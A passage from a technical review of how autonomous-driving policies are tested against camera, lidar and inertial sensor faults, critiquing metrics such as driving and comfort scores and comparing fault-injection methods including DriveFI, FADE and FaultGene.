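| Time to collision at least 1 s | Fail (0.5 s) | Pass (1.4 s) |
| Reaches the destination | Pass | Fail |

Reporting only mission success would favour the late-braking policy, even though it came within a metre of hitting someone. Collision counts don't distinguish the two policies, and a car that never moved would also pass if they were the only measure.

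A score that combines the criteria can rate a car that hits a pedestrian above one that stops safely. Many researchers use the driving score from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) defines it as route completion multiplied by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Suppose hitting a pedestrian halves the score. A car that hits the pedestrian and completes its route gets 50 points out of 100, while a car that detects the fault and stops safely after 40% of the route gets 40.

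Comfort scores can be even more misleading. Bench2Drive is a widely used set of 220 test routes in CARLA, each built around one difficult situation. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) compared eight driving models and found that the benchmark's comfort score correlated at 0.97 with the time a vehicle spent standing still. The score divides each run into one-second pieces, and every piece in which the car is stationary counts as comfortable. A policy that got stuck whenever its camera failed would score as more comfortable with the fault than without it. When the researchers corrected the calculation and scored comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06.

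A success rate can also hide differences in how a car drives. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) reports success and jitter separately. One system had similar success rates under Gaussian noise (86%) and speckle noise (88%), but its jitter was 44.8% under Gaussian noise and 20.0% under speckle noise.

Path error, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's, is a poor substitute for any of these criteria. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) removed every camera view except the front one from an end-to-end policy and tested it on recorded drives. The average path error rose by only 15%, from 0.59 to 0.68 m, but the collision rate of the planned paths more than doubled, from 0.09% to 0.22%. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a benchmark of driving models under corrupted sensor data, found that UniAD and another end-to-end model, VAD, looked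 robust by path error but did poorly on collision measures.

### Empty passes

If a robotaxi's camera freezes on an image of an empty road and nobody is near the crossing, the image happens to be correct, and the robotaxi passes the test without having to handle the fault. This is an empty pass, meaning one in which the policy didn't need the failed sensor. Empty passes are easy to produce by accident because most driving is uneventful, so a randomly timed fault usually occurs when it doesn't matter.

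*Bridging Past and Future* reports a test on recorded drives in which blank images replaced the camera images. The path error rose to 2.76 m, but the collision rate was still only 1.83%. A low collision rate on such recordings is therefore weak evidence that a policy can perceive its surroundings.

A fault-free run of the same scene shows whether the policy can handle the scene at all, but it doesn't reveal an empty pass. For that, the tester has to take away the other sensors too. In the crossing scene, a meaningful pass would produce this pattern:

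| Camera | Lidar and radar | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | Working | Car stops | The policy handles the scene without faults |
| Live | Off | Car stops | The policy can brake on the camera's evidence |
| Frozen | Off | Car hits the pedestrian | Only sensor data makes the car stop |
| Frozen | Working | Car stops | Lidar or radar made up for the frozen camera |

If the car also stops with the camera frozen and the other sensors off, something else must have stopped it, such as a stop line stored in its map, so the pass doesn't show that the policy can handle a frozen camera. The policy must also accept the data in the third row as normal. If switching off the lidar triggers an emergency stop, the tester should instead delete the pedestrian from the lidar and radar data.

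An easier control is to send a car that ignores its sensors through every scene. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did this on Dev10, a set of ten Bench2Drive routes that researchers often use for quick comparisons. Their car drove at a constant 5 m/s (18 km/h) and steered towards the next point on the route. Its driving score was 48.57, against 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD. It also succeeded on 20% of the routes. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that a success on Bench2Drive means finishing without infractions. On the routes where the car succeeded, a policy that lost all its sensors could still pass by following the route slowly.

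The test software can also steer in place of the policy. Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes discards the model's planned steering angle and steers towards the next route point instead. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues disabled this feature, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76 and its success rate from 30% to zero, while VAD's score barely changed. The standard controller might therefore hide a camera fault that ruined UniAD's planned steering, because the car would still follow the road.

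### Benchmarks that score detection alone

Researchers began with a simpler measurement. They corrupted recorded images or lidar data and counted how many objects a detector still found. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) turned two large driving datasets, nuScenes and Waymo, into tests of this kind. It defines robustness as

R = mP_R / P_C,

where P_C is the detector's score on clean data and mP_R is its average score over all types and intensities of corruption.

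Like a pass rate over a list of faults, this average can hide a complete failure under one common corruption.

Even a perfect detection score doesn't show how the car will respond to what it detects. Missing a parked car on the far side of the road can lower the score as much as missing a pedestrian on the crossing. An average over separate images may also fail to distinguish missing a pedestrian in one image out of ten, which is usually harmless, from missing the same pedestrian in ten consecutive images, which can be fatal. The score can also overstate the danger of an error, since a planner may brake for a badly located pedestrian just as it would for a correctly located one.

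Newer datasets still follow this format. *DRIVE-C* (2026) contains ten recorded driving scenes, each with a clean version and versions showing 12 types of camera corruption at five intensities, or 610 clips in total. The clips average 128 frames, about four seconds at the camera's original frame rate. They can help identify, with little effort, which corruptions are worth testing in closed loop, but recordings alone cannot show whether the car would have stopped.

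### Dropped frames on the ADDT bench

Yu and colleagues measured how lost camera images affect closed-loop driving. Their driving software ran on an Nvidia Jetson, a small embedded computer. CARLA, running on a workstation, simulated the road and supplied camera images at 10 Hz. A neural network converted the images into a bird's-eye view of the surroundings, which a planner and a controller used to drive the car. To simulate a dropped frame, they delayed its time stamp until the perception software rejected it as too old. A run failed if the car left its lane or hit another vehicle.

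Using the same test bench, *FaultGene* adds results for PilotNet, a small end-to-end network that converts a front-camera image directly into a steering command. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for each share of dropped frames.

| System | Task | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Vehicle following | 99.58 | 99.58 | 97.92 | 94.16 |
| Modular | Turning on a tight curve | 100.00 | 99.58 | 96.25 | 88.75 |
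| Modular | Overtaking | 97.08 | 87.50 | 73.75 | 54.58 |
| PilotNet | Lane following | 100.00 | 100.00 | 94.16 | 90.33 |
| PilotNet | Turning on a tight curve | 98.39 | 98.39 | 92.58 | 84.60 |

All the figures for the modular system match multiples of 1/240, which suggests 240 runs per setting. If so, failures rose from 7 to 109 in overtaking and from 1 to 14 in vehicle following. A developer who tested only vehicle following could report that the system survives the loss of a tenth of its images, even though it failed nearly half of its overtaking runs at that intensity.

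The table starts at 1% and has no fault-free column, so it doesn't show whether dropped frames contributed to any of the seven failures at 1%. The fall from 97.08% to 54.58%, however, is much too large to blame on ordinary driving errors.

The results are also weak evidence of how a policy would handle the robotaxi's frozen camera. At 10 images per second, losing one image increases the time between images from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. If each image has an independent 10% chance of being lost, any given five consecutive images have a one in 100,000 chance of all being lost. A policy could therefore pass at 10% without ever having to drive through a half-second gap.

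That makes the poor overtaking result somewhat puzzling, since isolated gaps of 0.2 seconds seem too short to cause so many failures. One possible explanation is that the computer could process images from six cameras at once. If each camera lost 10% of its images independently, about 47% of the combined views would lack at least one image. The losses may also have come in clusters. A test report should state whether the cameras lose images together and how long the longest gap lasts, because "10% dropped frames" can describe very different faults.

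It is also not entirely clear which system produced the modular results. Yu and colleagues describe a planner that chooses among a grid of candidate paths, but *FaultGene* attributes the same twelve percentages to a stack whose planner is a small neural network. Both describe the perception software as a neural network, so the figures are evidence about learned perception, though the planner tested may not have been a learned one.

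Finally, the criterion counts only crashes and lane departures as failures. Applied literally, it would count a car that stopped in its lane when images went missing as having overtaken successfully. Even the low success rates at 10% could therefore overstate performance.

### Lidar, positioning and inertial faults in Autoware

*Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025) reports a smaller experiment with more informative outcome classes. The researchers connected CARLA to Autoware, an open-source driving stack that can use a neural network to detect objects but plans its route and manoeuvres in separate modules. The simulated van drove a city route with a stop sign, a right turn, a pedestrian crossing and a junction without signals.

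Each fault started at one of five points on the route and lasted until the end of the run. The researchers either cut off a sensor's data or added strong random noise to it. They applied these faults to the lidar, satellite positioning and three parts of the inertial sensor: the accelerometer, the orientation estimate and the gyroscope, which measures how fast the van turns. They left out camera faults because the camera did not work in the version of Autoware they used.

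A run could end in a collision, a departure from the lane or route, a timeout after three minutes, or a completed route. Only a completed route counted as tolerating the fault, and the researchers classed a timeout as a safe failure. The van completed the route in all 25 control runs, which had ordinary sensor noise. The researchers then made 50 runs with faults, five for each combination in the table.

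| Faulty sensor | No data | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |
| Gyroscope | 5 completed | 3 collisions, 1 departure, 1 timeout |
| Accelerometer | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Orientation estimate | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed | 5 completed |

The lidar collisions are striking because missing data should be the easiest fault to detect. Autoware's perception software has health checks that can signal degraded perception so that the vehicle slows down or stops, but in these runs the van kept driving until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. Strong lidar noise made the van stop every time, so losing all lidar data was more dangerous than receiving noisy data. Complete loss of a sensor is not always the worst case, though. Gyroscope noise was more dangerous than missing gyroscope data, because Autoware ignored the missing measurements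 and corrected the van's heading by matching lidar data to a map, whereas noisy measurements gave Autoware a wrong heading between corrections.

The timeouts were less clearly safe. The researchers infer that the van "probably stopped", and confirm that it neither collided nor left its lane. But a van that stops in its lane for the rest of a run may block traffic, and the outcome classes don't record where it stopped or what was behind it.

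The ten passes with faulty satellite positioning do not show that the system can handle bad satellite data. The researchers explain that the position estimate on this route relied mainly on matching lidar data to a map, so disturbing the satellite signal changed nothing. They warn that this does not make satellite positioning unimportant, since it could matter more on an open highway with few features for the lidar to match. Running the same faults on such a road would be the natural control.

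The researchers attribute all 35 completed runs to lidar corrections. Saying that Autoware tolerated 35 of 50 faults would be accurate but misleading, because it suggests broad robustness in a system that depended on one sensor.

The strength of the satellite noise is also open to question. The researchers equated its standard deviation of 0.0002 degrees with about 10 m, but 0.0002 degrees of latitude is about 22 m. The mistake doesn't affect the outcome here, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to claim that a vehicle survives position errors of a stated size.

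Because results with gyroscope noise varied, the researchers repeated that fault five more times at each starting point. The 25 extra runs produced 14 collisions, five departures and six timeouts. At the right turn, the original run ended in a timeout, so the researchers would have classed the fault as a safe failure if they had run it only once. The five repeats there ended in three collisions and two departures.

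### End-to-end and vision-language policies under camera noise

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) provides the best closed-loop evidence on recent learned policies. The researchers ran five end-to-end models on the ten Dev10 routes with clean sensor data, with noisy data, and with noisy data plus test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model to the data it receives while driving. The noise was Gaussian, at the strongest of five intensities.

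Adaptation raised the driving score of all five models. For TransFuser++, it reduced the share of routes with a collision from 70% to 40%. SimLingo, a driving policy built around a language model, also improved on success rate and collisions. The technique probably helps, but collisions on 40% of routes are too many for TransFuser++ to count as surviving the noise.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Each of the ten routes was run once, so a fall from 70% to 40% means three fewer routes with a collision. Where the researchers tried several configurations, they reported the one with the highest driving score after adaptation, which favours the technique. On the same ten routes, a car that ignored its sensors came within five points of UniAD and VAD. In the recorded-drive tests, adaptation worsened performance in some scenarios, so a developer would need to check whether it causes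 collisions on routes that the unadapted policy handles well.

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* describes a different approach, in which the network gives less weight to sensor data it estimates to be unreliable. Its tests in CARLA corrupt the camera, the lidar or both. For each route, the researchers draw one type of camera fault and one type of lidar fault at random and apply them to every frame. They keep the test routes out of training and include some fault intensities beyond the training range, which makes it harder for the policy to pass by memorizing the faults.

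Applying a fault from the first frame makes the test easier in one respect, because the policy never has to detect a sensor change in the middle of a drive, as the robotaxi must 40 m before the crossing. The paper also defines robustness relative to the same type of network without the new weighting, so a policy can count as "robust" while crashing often, provided the network without the weighting crashes more. This definition is reasonable for comparing designs but doesn't support a claim about safety on the road.

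*PriorEye* (2026) gives an end-to-end policy stored images of the place where it is driving, to rely on when dirt covers the front camera. The researchers laid images of real lens contamination over the camera picture. Severe mud reduced the ordinary policy's score by 53.2% and the score of the policy with stored images by 32.5%.

Stored images can show where the road bends but not who is crossing it today. At the crossing, they would probably show an empty road, as the frozen camera does. The test also isn't fully closed-loop. It uses the second version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that, as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues point out, scores a single plan without letting the policy revise it. The test therefore can't measure whether the policy would change its plan after a late detection.

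Evidence on vision-language models, which process images and text together, is thinner still. *RoboDriveVLM* finds that language-driven models hold up better under sensor corruption than UniAD and VAD. Two of them, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, did worse than the others. The paper attributes this to their multi-step reasoning, because a misreading of the corrupted image can carry over from one step to the next. Relative collision measures of 100–200% can't confirm that the language-driven models are safe, though the paper treats them as doing so. The absolute collision rate is also needed, because a small increase in a high rate is still dangerous.

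*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests models of up to 10 billion parameters, including the driving model Alpamayo-1.5, on corrupted camera images. It measures how accurate their answers are and how well their confidence matches how often they are right (calibration). Calibration could be useful for a fallback, since a drop in the model's confidence as mud builds up could trigger a slowdown. But a correct answer about a pedestrian doesn't show that the car would brake in time.

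### Training with sensors removed

A policy trained only with a working camera may never learn to drive without one. Developers can use modality dropout, which randomly removes a sensor's data during training so that the network has to use the others. *MambaFusion* (2026) applies it to an object detector, with a dropout probability of 0.15. Without camera data, the detector kept 87.9% of its score on nuScenes' combined measure of detection quality. Without lidar data, it kept 79.7% of that score and 67.3% of its score on a narrower measure of detection precision.

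The paper concludes that the system preserves "essential safety margins". The figures don't establish this, because they are averages over objects and involve no driving. If the missing third of objects includes pedestrians at 26 m, there is no safety margin left at the crossing.

Robustness depends on how developers remove sensors during training. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes a detector that learns to work from cameras alone before it learns to combine them with lidar. When the researchers skipped the camera-only phase or trained everything together, the detector coped much worse with lidar loss, probably because a network that has lidar from the start has little need to learn distances from images. The full method improved three detectors on clean data and in all five sensor-failure settings, so robustness can improve without reducing accuracy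 in normal conditions.

Indiscriminate dropout can sharply reduce a policy's success rate. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a physical two-armed robot whose policy, like many driving policies, learned by imitation. Across six tasks, the ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, but in only 2 of 30 when the researchers blanked out all visual input with a 10% probability each time the policy planned its next movements.

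Their method estimates which sensor the policy depends on most and removes that one during training. With the same intermittent loss of vision, the policy succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts. A policy trained with random dropout, and without an additional term that discourages dependence on a single sensor, failed many tasks even with its vision intact. Targeted dropout therefore seems to have removed almost all of the fault's effect, but the robot still failed half the time. A driving-policy developer who reported only that a fault caused no loss of performance could conceal an equally low success rate without the fault.

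A more basic problem for the robotaxi is that these methods mostly train a network to cope with missing data. The network can learn to rely on lidar when the camera image is blank, but a frozen image looks valid and gives no such cue. A developer who wants the policy to survive a freeze should therefore train it on frozen images in scenes where the lidar shows a pedestrian and the correct response is to brake. The tests should use different scenes and freeze durations from the training, because otherwise the policy may pass only because it has learned the training examples.

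## Searching simulation for the most dangerous faults

A developer can test a simple camera freeze almost exhaustively in one scene, because 435 runs cover the relevant start times and durations in steps of 0.1 seconds. This stops being practical once the tests include other faults and other scenes. Suppose the developer wants to try 40 types of fault at four intensities each, with the same 29 start times and 15 durations, in 100 traffic scenes:

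40 × 4 × 29 × 15 × 100 = 6,960,000 runs

At one minute per run, one computer would need about 13 years. A hundred computers would finish in seven weeks, but by then the developer may have retrained the policy. Testing pairs of faults would take far longer. Forty fault types form 780 pairs, each with 16 combinations of intensities. Even if both faults always start and stop together, that makes 543 million runs, or about 1,000 years on one computer.

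Developers therefore have to choose which simulations to run. They can draw faults at random or use a search algorithm that predicts or learns which faults are dangerous and concentrates on those. The coverage premise, that the chosen faults include the dangerous ones, depends on how well the selection method works.

### Random injection

In random injection, a program randomly picks a fault, where to inject it and when to start it, then runs the scene and compares the result with fault-free driving. It repeats this until the budget runs out or the results are precise enough.

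*AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) presented an early fault injector for driving software, connected to the CARLA simulator and to a neural network trained by imitation to drive with a single front camera. The injector can corrupt the camera images, the hardware, the network's internal weights or the timing of its commands. It doesn't use the outcome of one run to choose the next. Delaying the network's commands by up to 30 frames greatly increased the number of traffic violations per kilometre. At 15 frames per second, a 30-frame delay lasts two seconds, in which the robotaxi would travel 28 m at 50 km/h.

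Noise, patches and water drops on the image also made success rates vary more between scenarios, so the average success rate with water drops would be a poor predictor of success in any particular scene. AVFI also measures the time between a fault and the first violation, which is roughly the time available for a monitor to detect a silent fault.

*Kayotee* (Jha, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar approach to Nvidia's driving software, injecting faults at random places in the graphics processor until the results reached a required confidence level. Because even fault-free runs differ slightly in closed-loop simulation, Kayotee records the normal range of each measured value over many such runs. It counts a fault as having an effect only if a value falls outside its range or the software crashes or hangs. The paper gives no numerical results because Nvidia's software is proprietary.

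With random injection, the share of failing runs estimates a failure rate, provided the program draws faults as often as they occur in reality. But when dangerous faults are rare, most runs test harmless ones. If one setting in 1,000 is dangerous, 1,000 random runs have a 37% chance of missing every dangerous setting.

### DriveFI

A program can avoid many of those wasted runs if it can predict a fault's outcome without simulating it. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) did this with DriveFI, which uses a Bayesian network, a model that represents variables as points connected by arrows from causes to effects, with probabilities attached. The researchers based the arrows on the structure of the driving software. For example, the planner's output influences the throttle, which influences the speed.

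DriveFI considers 41 fault types. Each sets one variable in the software to a wrong value for a single camera frame, for example by deleting an obstacle or commanding full throttle. The search has five steps:

1. Train the Bayesian network on simulated drives with and without random faults.
2. Drive each test scenario without faults and record every variable in every frame.
3. For each frame and each fault type, fix the corrupted variable at its wrong value and predict the car's speed, position and heading one frame later.
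4. Calculate the safety margin δ = d_safe − d_stop, where d_safe is the distance to the nearest object and d_stop is the distance the car needs to stop. List the fault if δ is positive without it and zero or negative with it.
5. Simulate only the listed faults.

One scenario with Baidu's Apollo software had 2,400 frames, which gives 41 × 2,400 = 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days. DriveFI searched three such scenarios and listed 561 faults in less than four hours. Simulating those faults took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82%) led to a hazard, defined as the car coming within 1 m of an object ahead or leaving the lane. By comparison, 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards.

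Jha and colleagues report a speed-up of 3,690 times, which is 615 days divided by four hours. The four hours leave out 54 hours of simulation, but the search covered three scenarios, while the 615 days are for an exhaustive test of only one. Correcting for both gives a factor of about 760. The four hours also seem to exclude the runs needed to train the Bayesian network, so the real gain is smaller, though probably still large.

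The comparison with random injection is less convincing. The 460 confirmed hazards are about one in 640 of the 295,200 possible faults in the three scenarios, so drawing all 5,000 random runs from that list should have produced about eight hazards. Most of the random runs seem to have used other faults and scenes. In 2,400 of these runs, for example, the researchers flipped bits in the graphics processor while Nvidia's software drove on a motorway. Longer faults at random times did cause a few hazards, such as when the throttle stayed at its maximum for 30 frames. The result that weeks of random injection produced no hazards therefore applies only to faults lasting a single frame or computing step.

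DriveFI may help coverage most by showing when faults are most dangerous. Only 68 of the 7,200 frames were critical. In one scenario, the critical frames were those in which the software first detected a pedestrian or the car began to brake. A tester with a fixed grid of start times could add more start times around these moments.

The method has two drawbacks for testing sensor faults. First, it corrupts variables inside the software instead of sensor data. The most common critical fault was a wrong throttle value (24% of the 561), which no camera fault produces directly. Second, it predicts only one frame ahead. In the opening scene, the robotaxi has a margin of 12 m when the pedestrian steps out. At DriveFI's rate of 7.5 frames per second, one lost frame uses up about 1.9 m, so the fault would look harmless, but a freeze of 0.9 seconds would use up the whole margin. To find such freezes,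 a developer would have to extend the prediction to cover their full length.

The results also don't show how many dangerous faults DriveFI missed. The 82% is the share of its predictions that proved correct, and nobody simulated the faults it didn't list as dangerous. A developer could check by simulating a random sample of them. If none of 300 sampled faults caused a hazard, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the unlisted faults were dangerous. That could still leave nearly 3,000 dangerous faults among the roughly 295,000 unlisted ones, five times as many as DriveFI listed.

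### Learning from earlier runs

DriveFI needs a diagram of the software, which an end-to-end policy may not offer. Other methods treat the system as a closed box and learn from the results of earlier runs which faults to try next. Moradi, Oakes and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-Based Fault Injection*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts them to increase a numerical reward. They tested an adaptive cruise control, which keeps the car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The program makes the speed sensor stick at a wrong value, and chooses that value and the moment when the fault starts. For gaps of up to 200 m, its reward is

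(10/x)² + 0.1v − t,

where x is the gap to the vehicle ahead in metres, v is the car's speed and t is the time since the start of the run. The first term is 1 at a gap of 10 m and 100 at a gap of 1 m, so the program earns most by bringing the cars very close together. Subtracting t favours faults that cause danger early.

The program found its first critical fault after three simulations, while random injection took 15 on average. In 100 simulations it found 19 critical faults, compared with three for random injection. Critical faults include those that brought the vehicle closer than the set safe distance without causing a crash.

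These counts don't include the work of designing the reward, which took repeated trial and error. When Moradi and colleagues removed the speed term, for example, the program found fewer critical faults. They also warn that a set-up for one scenario can't simply be reused in another. A developer with 100 scenes might therefore spend more time adjusting rewards than the search saves in simulation.

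Sedaghatbaf, Moradi and colleagues (2022), in *DELFASE*, avoid designing a reward by hand by training two neural networks together. A generator proposes faults, and a discriminator predicts whether each would bring the car within 4 m of the one ahead. The program simulates the proposed faults, labels them by outcome, and trains both networks on the labels. In its "active" mode, it selects for training the faults whose outcomes the discriminator predicted with the least certainty, because it learns most from them. They again tested a cruise control, but here the fault added an error to the acceleration command, and the search varied the error's size, start and duration.

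| Method | Injected fault | Guided search | Random injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFI | One-frame error in a software variable | 460 hazards in 561 runs | None in 5,000 runs |
| Reinforcement learning | Stuck speed reading | 19 critical faults in 100 runs | 3 in 100 runs |
| DELFASE, active mode | Error in the acceleration command | Up to 89% of faults critical | About 10% |
| DELFASE, random training selection | Error in the acceleration command | Up to 81% of faults critical | About 10% |

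The percentages that Sedaghatbaf and colleagues call "fault coverage" don't measure the coverage that a robustness claim needs. A search that injected camera freezes of 1.41, 1.42 and 1.43 seconds into the same scene could cause a collision every time and score 100%, despite finding only one weakness. DELFASE ranks candidates partly to avoid such repetition, but the percentage doesn't show how well this works. A count of distinct failures, grouped by scene and cause, would be more informative.

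### FADE

Tian and colleagues test Apollo with FADE, a form of fuzzing, which means running a system on many automatically varied inputs to see what breaks it. Besides the 16 camera fault models, FADE has eight for lidar, including a shifted or rotated sensor, lost laser beams, and interference from other cars' lidars. It can also inject camera and lidar faults together when they share a cause, such as strong light.

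FADE chooses the settings of each fault, such as the size and position of a patch of mud, with a genetic algorithm:

1. Generate 100 traffic scenes and run each without a fault. Drop any scene in which Apollo already breaks a safety rule.
2. Create several random versions of the fault and run the scene with each.
3. Score each version by how much it shortens the time to collision and how far it moves the car from its fault-free path.
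4. Keep the four best versions, mix their settings, change some settings at random, and run the new versions.
5. Stop when the best four remain the same for three generations.

The first step lets the researchers attribute later violations to the fault. The table gives the average number of violations for some faults. These figures seem to be numbers of scenes out of 100.

| Camera fault | Violations | Lidar fault | Violations |
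|---|---|---|---|
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Noise from a faulty circuit | 51.0 |
| Rotated camera | 0.6 | Lost laser beams | 60.8 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Shifted lidar | 90.6 |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | Rotated lidar | 95.0 |

Apollo handled camera faults much better than lidar faults. A rotated camera rarely mattered because Apollo takes distances mainly from lidar, but a rotated lidar gave wrong positions that the camera couldn't correct. FADE also found that colour faults could make Apollo misread traffic lights. When a fault tinted the image light red, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped at the junction. A light yellow tint made it mistake yellow lights for green and drive through.

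The low figures don't prove that Apollo is safe with a misty lens. Tian and colleagues count a fault as causing violations in a scene only if more than five versions of it do. A scene in which the search found five dangerous patterns of mist would therefore not count, though one such pattern is enough to refute a claim that the car survives mist. The high figures may overstate the danger, because blocking another road user and failing to reach the destination both count as violations. A car that detected the fault and stopped safely could therefore fail.

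The search found more violations than random versions of the same faults produced in the same scenes. The fault model also mattered a great deal, because even a powerful search can't make up for a model that leaves out the harmful part of a fault. Replacing the overexposure model with the "increased brightness" corruption from an existing benchmark, while keeping the same search, reduced the average from 28.1 violations to 9.6.

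The results also depend on the range of settings the algorithm may search. It will find violations more easily if it may rotate the lidar by 20° than if the limit is 2°. A genetic algorithm can't guarantee thorough exploration whatever the range, although Tian and colleagues argue that theirs does. Its four best versions may stay the same for three generations because they are the worst possible, or because the algorithm is stuck near one weakness and has never tried the settings that would expose another.

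### FaultGene

*FaultGene* aims to reduce the time engineers spend writing fault tests. An engineer supplies an ordinary driving scenario and describes the fault's type, start condition and intensity. A language model then writes a program that runs the scenario with the fault.

The developers trained the model on 600 corrected tests and evaluated it on 200 other combinations of scenario and fault. To produce each corrected one, a version of the model without this training first wrote a test, which ran on the hardware-in-the-loop bench that Yu and colleagues built. A second model then compared a video of the run with a video of a test that engineers had written by hand. If the test failed to run, departed from the intended scene or had no harmful effect, the first model received a list of the problems and tried again.

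| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Modular system: tests that compile | 68% | 96% |
| Modular system: compiled tests that run to the end | 81% | 93% |
| End-to-end system: tests that compile | 71% | 94% |
| End-to-end system: compiled tests that run to the end | 74% | 90% |

The product of the two rates, which is the share of usable tests, rose from about 55% to 89% for the modular system and from about 53% to 85% for the end-to-end one. Preparation takes 10 minutes per fault type instead of an estimated 12 hours. A campaign of 1,000 runs with 20 fault types still takes 203 hours, down from 440, because the runs themselves take 200 hours either way.

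The correction loop creates a problem for robustness claims. If a fault doesn't degrade the driving, the loop may request a stronger one. This helps produce tests that expose failures, but it treats a test that the policy survives as defective. Suppose the robotaxi copes well with a 1.5-second freeze. The loop could lengthen the freeze to 2.5 seconds, which is beyond the claimed limit, and record a failure. The loop runs only while the developers prepare the training examples, but the finished model learns from tests selected in this way. A developer who uses the model should therefore check that each test has the requested intensity and keep the tests that the policy passes.

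The overtaking results show no consistent tendency for FaultGene to write tests that are too harsh. With 5% of camera frames dropped, overtaking succeeded in 71.69% of FaultGene's tests, against 73.75% on the reference bench. At 10%, it succeeded in 62.33% of FaultGene's tests, against 54.58% on the bench, so the generated tests had about a sixth fewer failures. If each figure comes from about 240 runs, this difference could still be due to chance. The developers aimed only to reproduce which situations are most sensitive to a fault, and they largely succeeded. The generated tests are less suitable for estimating how often the car fails.

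FaultGene adds to coverage indirectly by reducing preparation work. Engineers still have to name the faults to test, but they can work through a longer list.

### Counterexamples and failure rates

The developer claims that the robotaxi's policy stops short of an occupied crossing for every camera freeze of up to 1.5 seconds. A single genuine collision within those limits refutes the claim, however unlikely the collision was. Search is the right tool for finding such counterexamples. If it finds one, the developer must improve the policy or narrow the claim.

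The share of failing runs in a search does not measure how often faults would cause failures on the road, because the algorithm is designed to pick dangerous faults. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of real camera freezes are short and harmless, and that the policy fails in 20% of the long ones. The policy would then fail in 0.2% of freezes on the road, but a search that spends 90% of its runs on long freezes would record failures in 18% of its runs.

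Importance sampling can sometimes recover the real failure rate by weighting each failure by p/q, where p is the probability of the fault in reality and q is the probability that the search picks it. Long freezes make up 1% of real freezes and 90% of the runs, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.90, or 1/90. Dividing the 18% failure rate in the runs by 90 gives the correct rate of 0.2%.

This weighting works only if the tester knows both probabilities and the search can pick every fault that might cause a failure. DriveFI never simulates the faults it rules out, so weighting cannot account for any dangerous ones among them. In a genetic algorithm, each choice depends on earlier results, which makes q, the probability that the search picks a given fault, hard to calculate. The real-world probability, p, has to come from records of how often and for how long real cameras freeze. A developer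 who needs a failure rate will usually do better with a separate set of random runs.

A counterexample may also be false. Suppose a programming error makes a simulated radar lose every object directly behind a lamp post. Random injection would trigger this error only occasionally. A search algorithm that rewards near misses would score faults in this spot highly, keep returning to it, and fill the report with failures that can't happen on the road.

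Engineers can check whether a failure is a product of simulator error by repeating it in a second simulator, on the hardware bench or on a test track. Tian and colleagues repeated failures with a real car for five kinds of fault, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, they reproduced 60% of the selected failures with a partly covered camera lens, 82% with a rotated lidar, and 92% with strong light on both sensors. This suggests that most of FADE's failures for these faults were not products of simulator errors. False counterexamples waste engineers' time but don't make an unsafe car look safe. Simulator errors that hide real failures are more dangerous, and a search inside the simulator can't find those failures.

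Moradi and colleagues acknowledge that a search that finds no critical fault doesn't show that none exists, because a badly designed reward can send the program in the wrong direction. With random injection, a developer can calculate how likely the runs were to miss a danger of a given frequency. Guided search has no such simple formula, and a reader told only that a search found no failures can't tell whether it made a thousand well-chosen runs or ten poor ones.

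Developers can test the search algorithm by planting a known weakness in a copy of the policy and counting how many runs the algorithm needs to find it. For example, they can make the copy ignore the lidar whenever a freeze starts between 31 and 33 m from the crossing. If the algorithm usually finds this weakness within 500 runs, then 5,000 runs without a failure on the real policy are fair evidence against weaknesses of that kind, but weaker evidence against smaller weaknesses or ones with a different cause.

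### Combining search with hazard analysis

A search can find only faults in the space it explores. FADE's 24 fault models include neither a frozen image nor a delayed one, so it cannot test what happens when the robotaxi's camera repeats its last picture. A fault tree for the crossing does lead to that fault. But a hazard analysis rarely shows which fault settings are dangerous. For example, an engineer could hardly have deduced from a diagram that the direction of rotation would matter so much in the junction experiment by Nascimento and colleagues.

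It therefore makes sense to use hazard analysis to set the types of fault and the limits of their settings, and then to search within those limits for the worst settings. Using hazard analysis to choose the start time as well can leave some runs without an active fault. In the openpilot experiment, active faults timed by STPA were more likely to cause a hazard than randomly timed ones, but in about a third of the guided runs the chosen situation never arose, so no fault became active. For faults with only two or three settings, such as a simple freeze, a developer may be able to test every point on a grid instead of using a search algorithm. DriveFI's 98,400 runs would take 615 days on one computer but only about 15 hours on 1,000, and an exhaustive test can miss only settings that fall between grid points.

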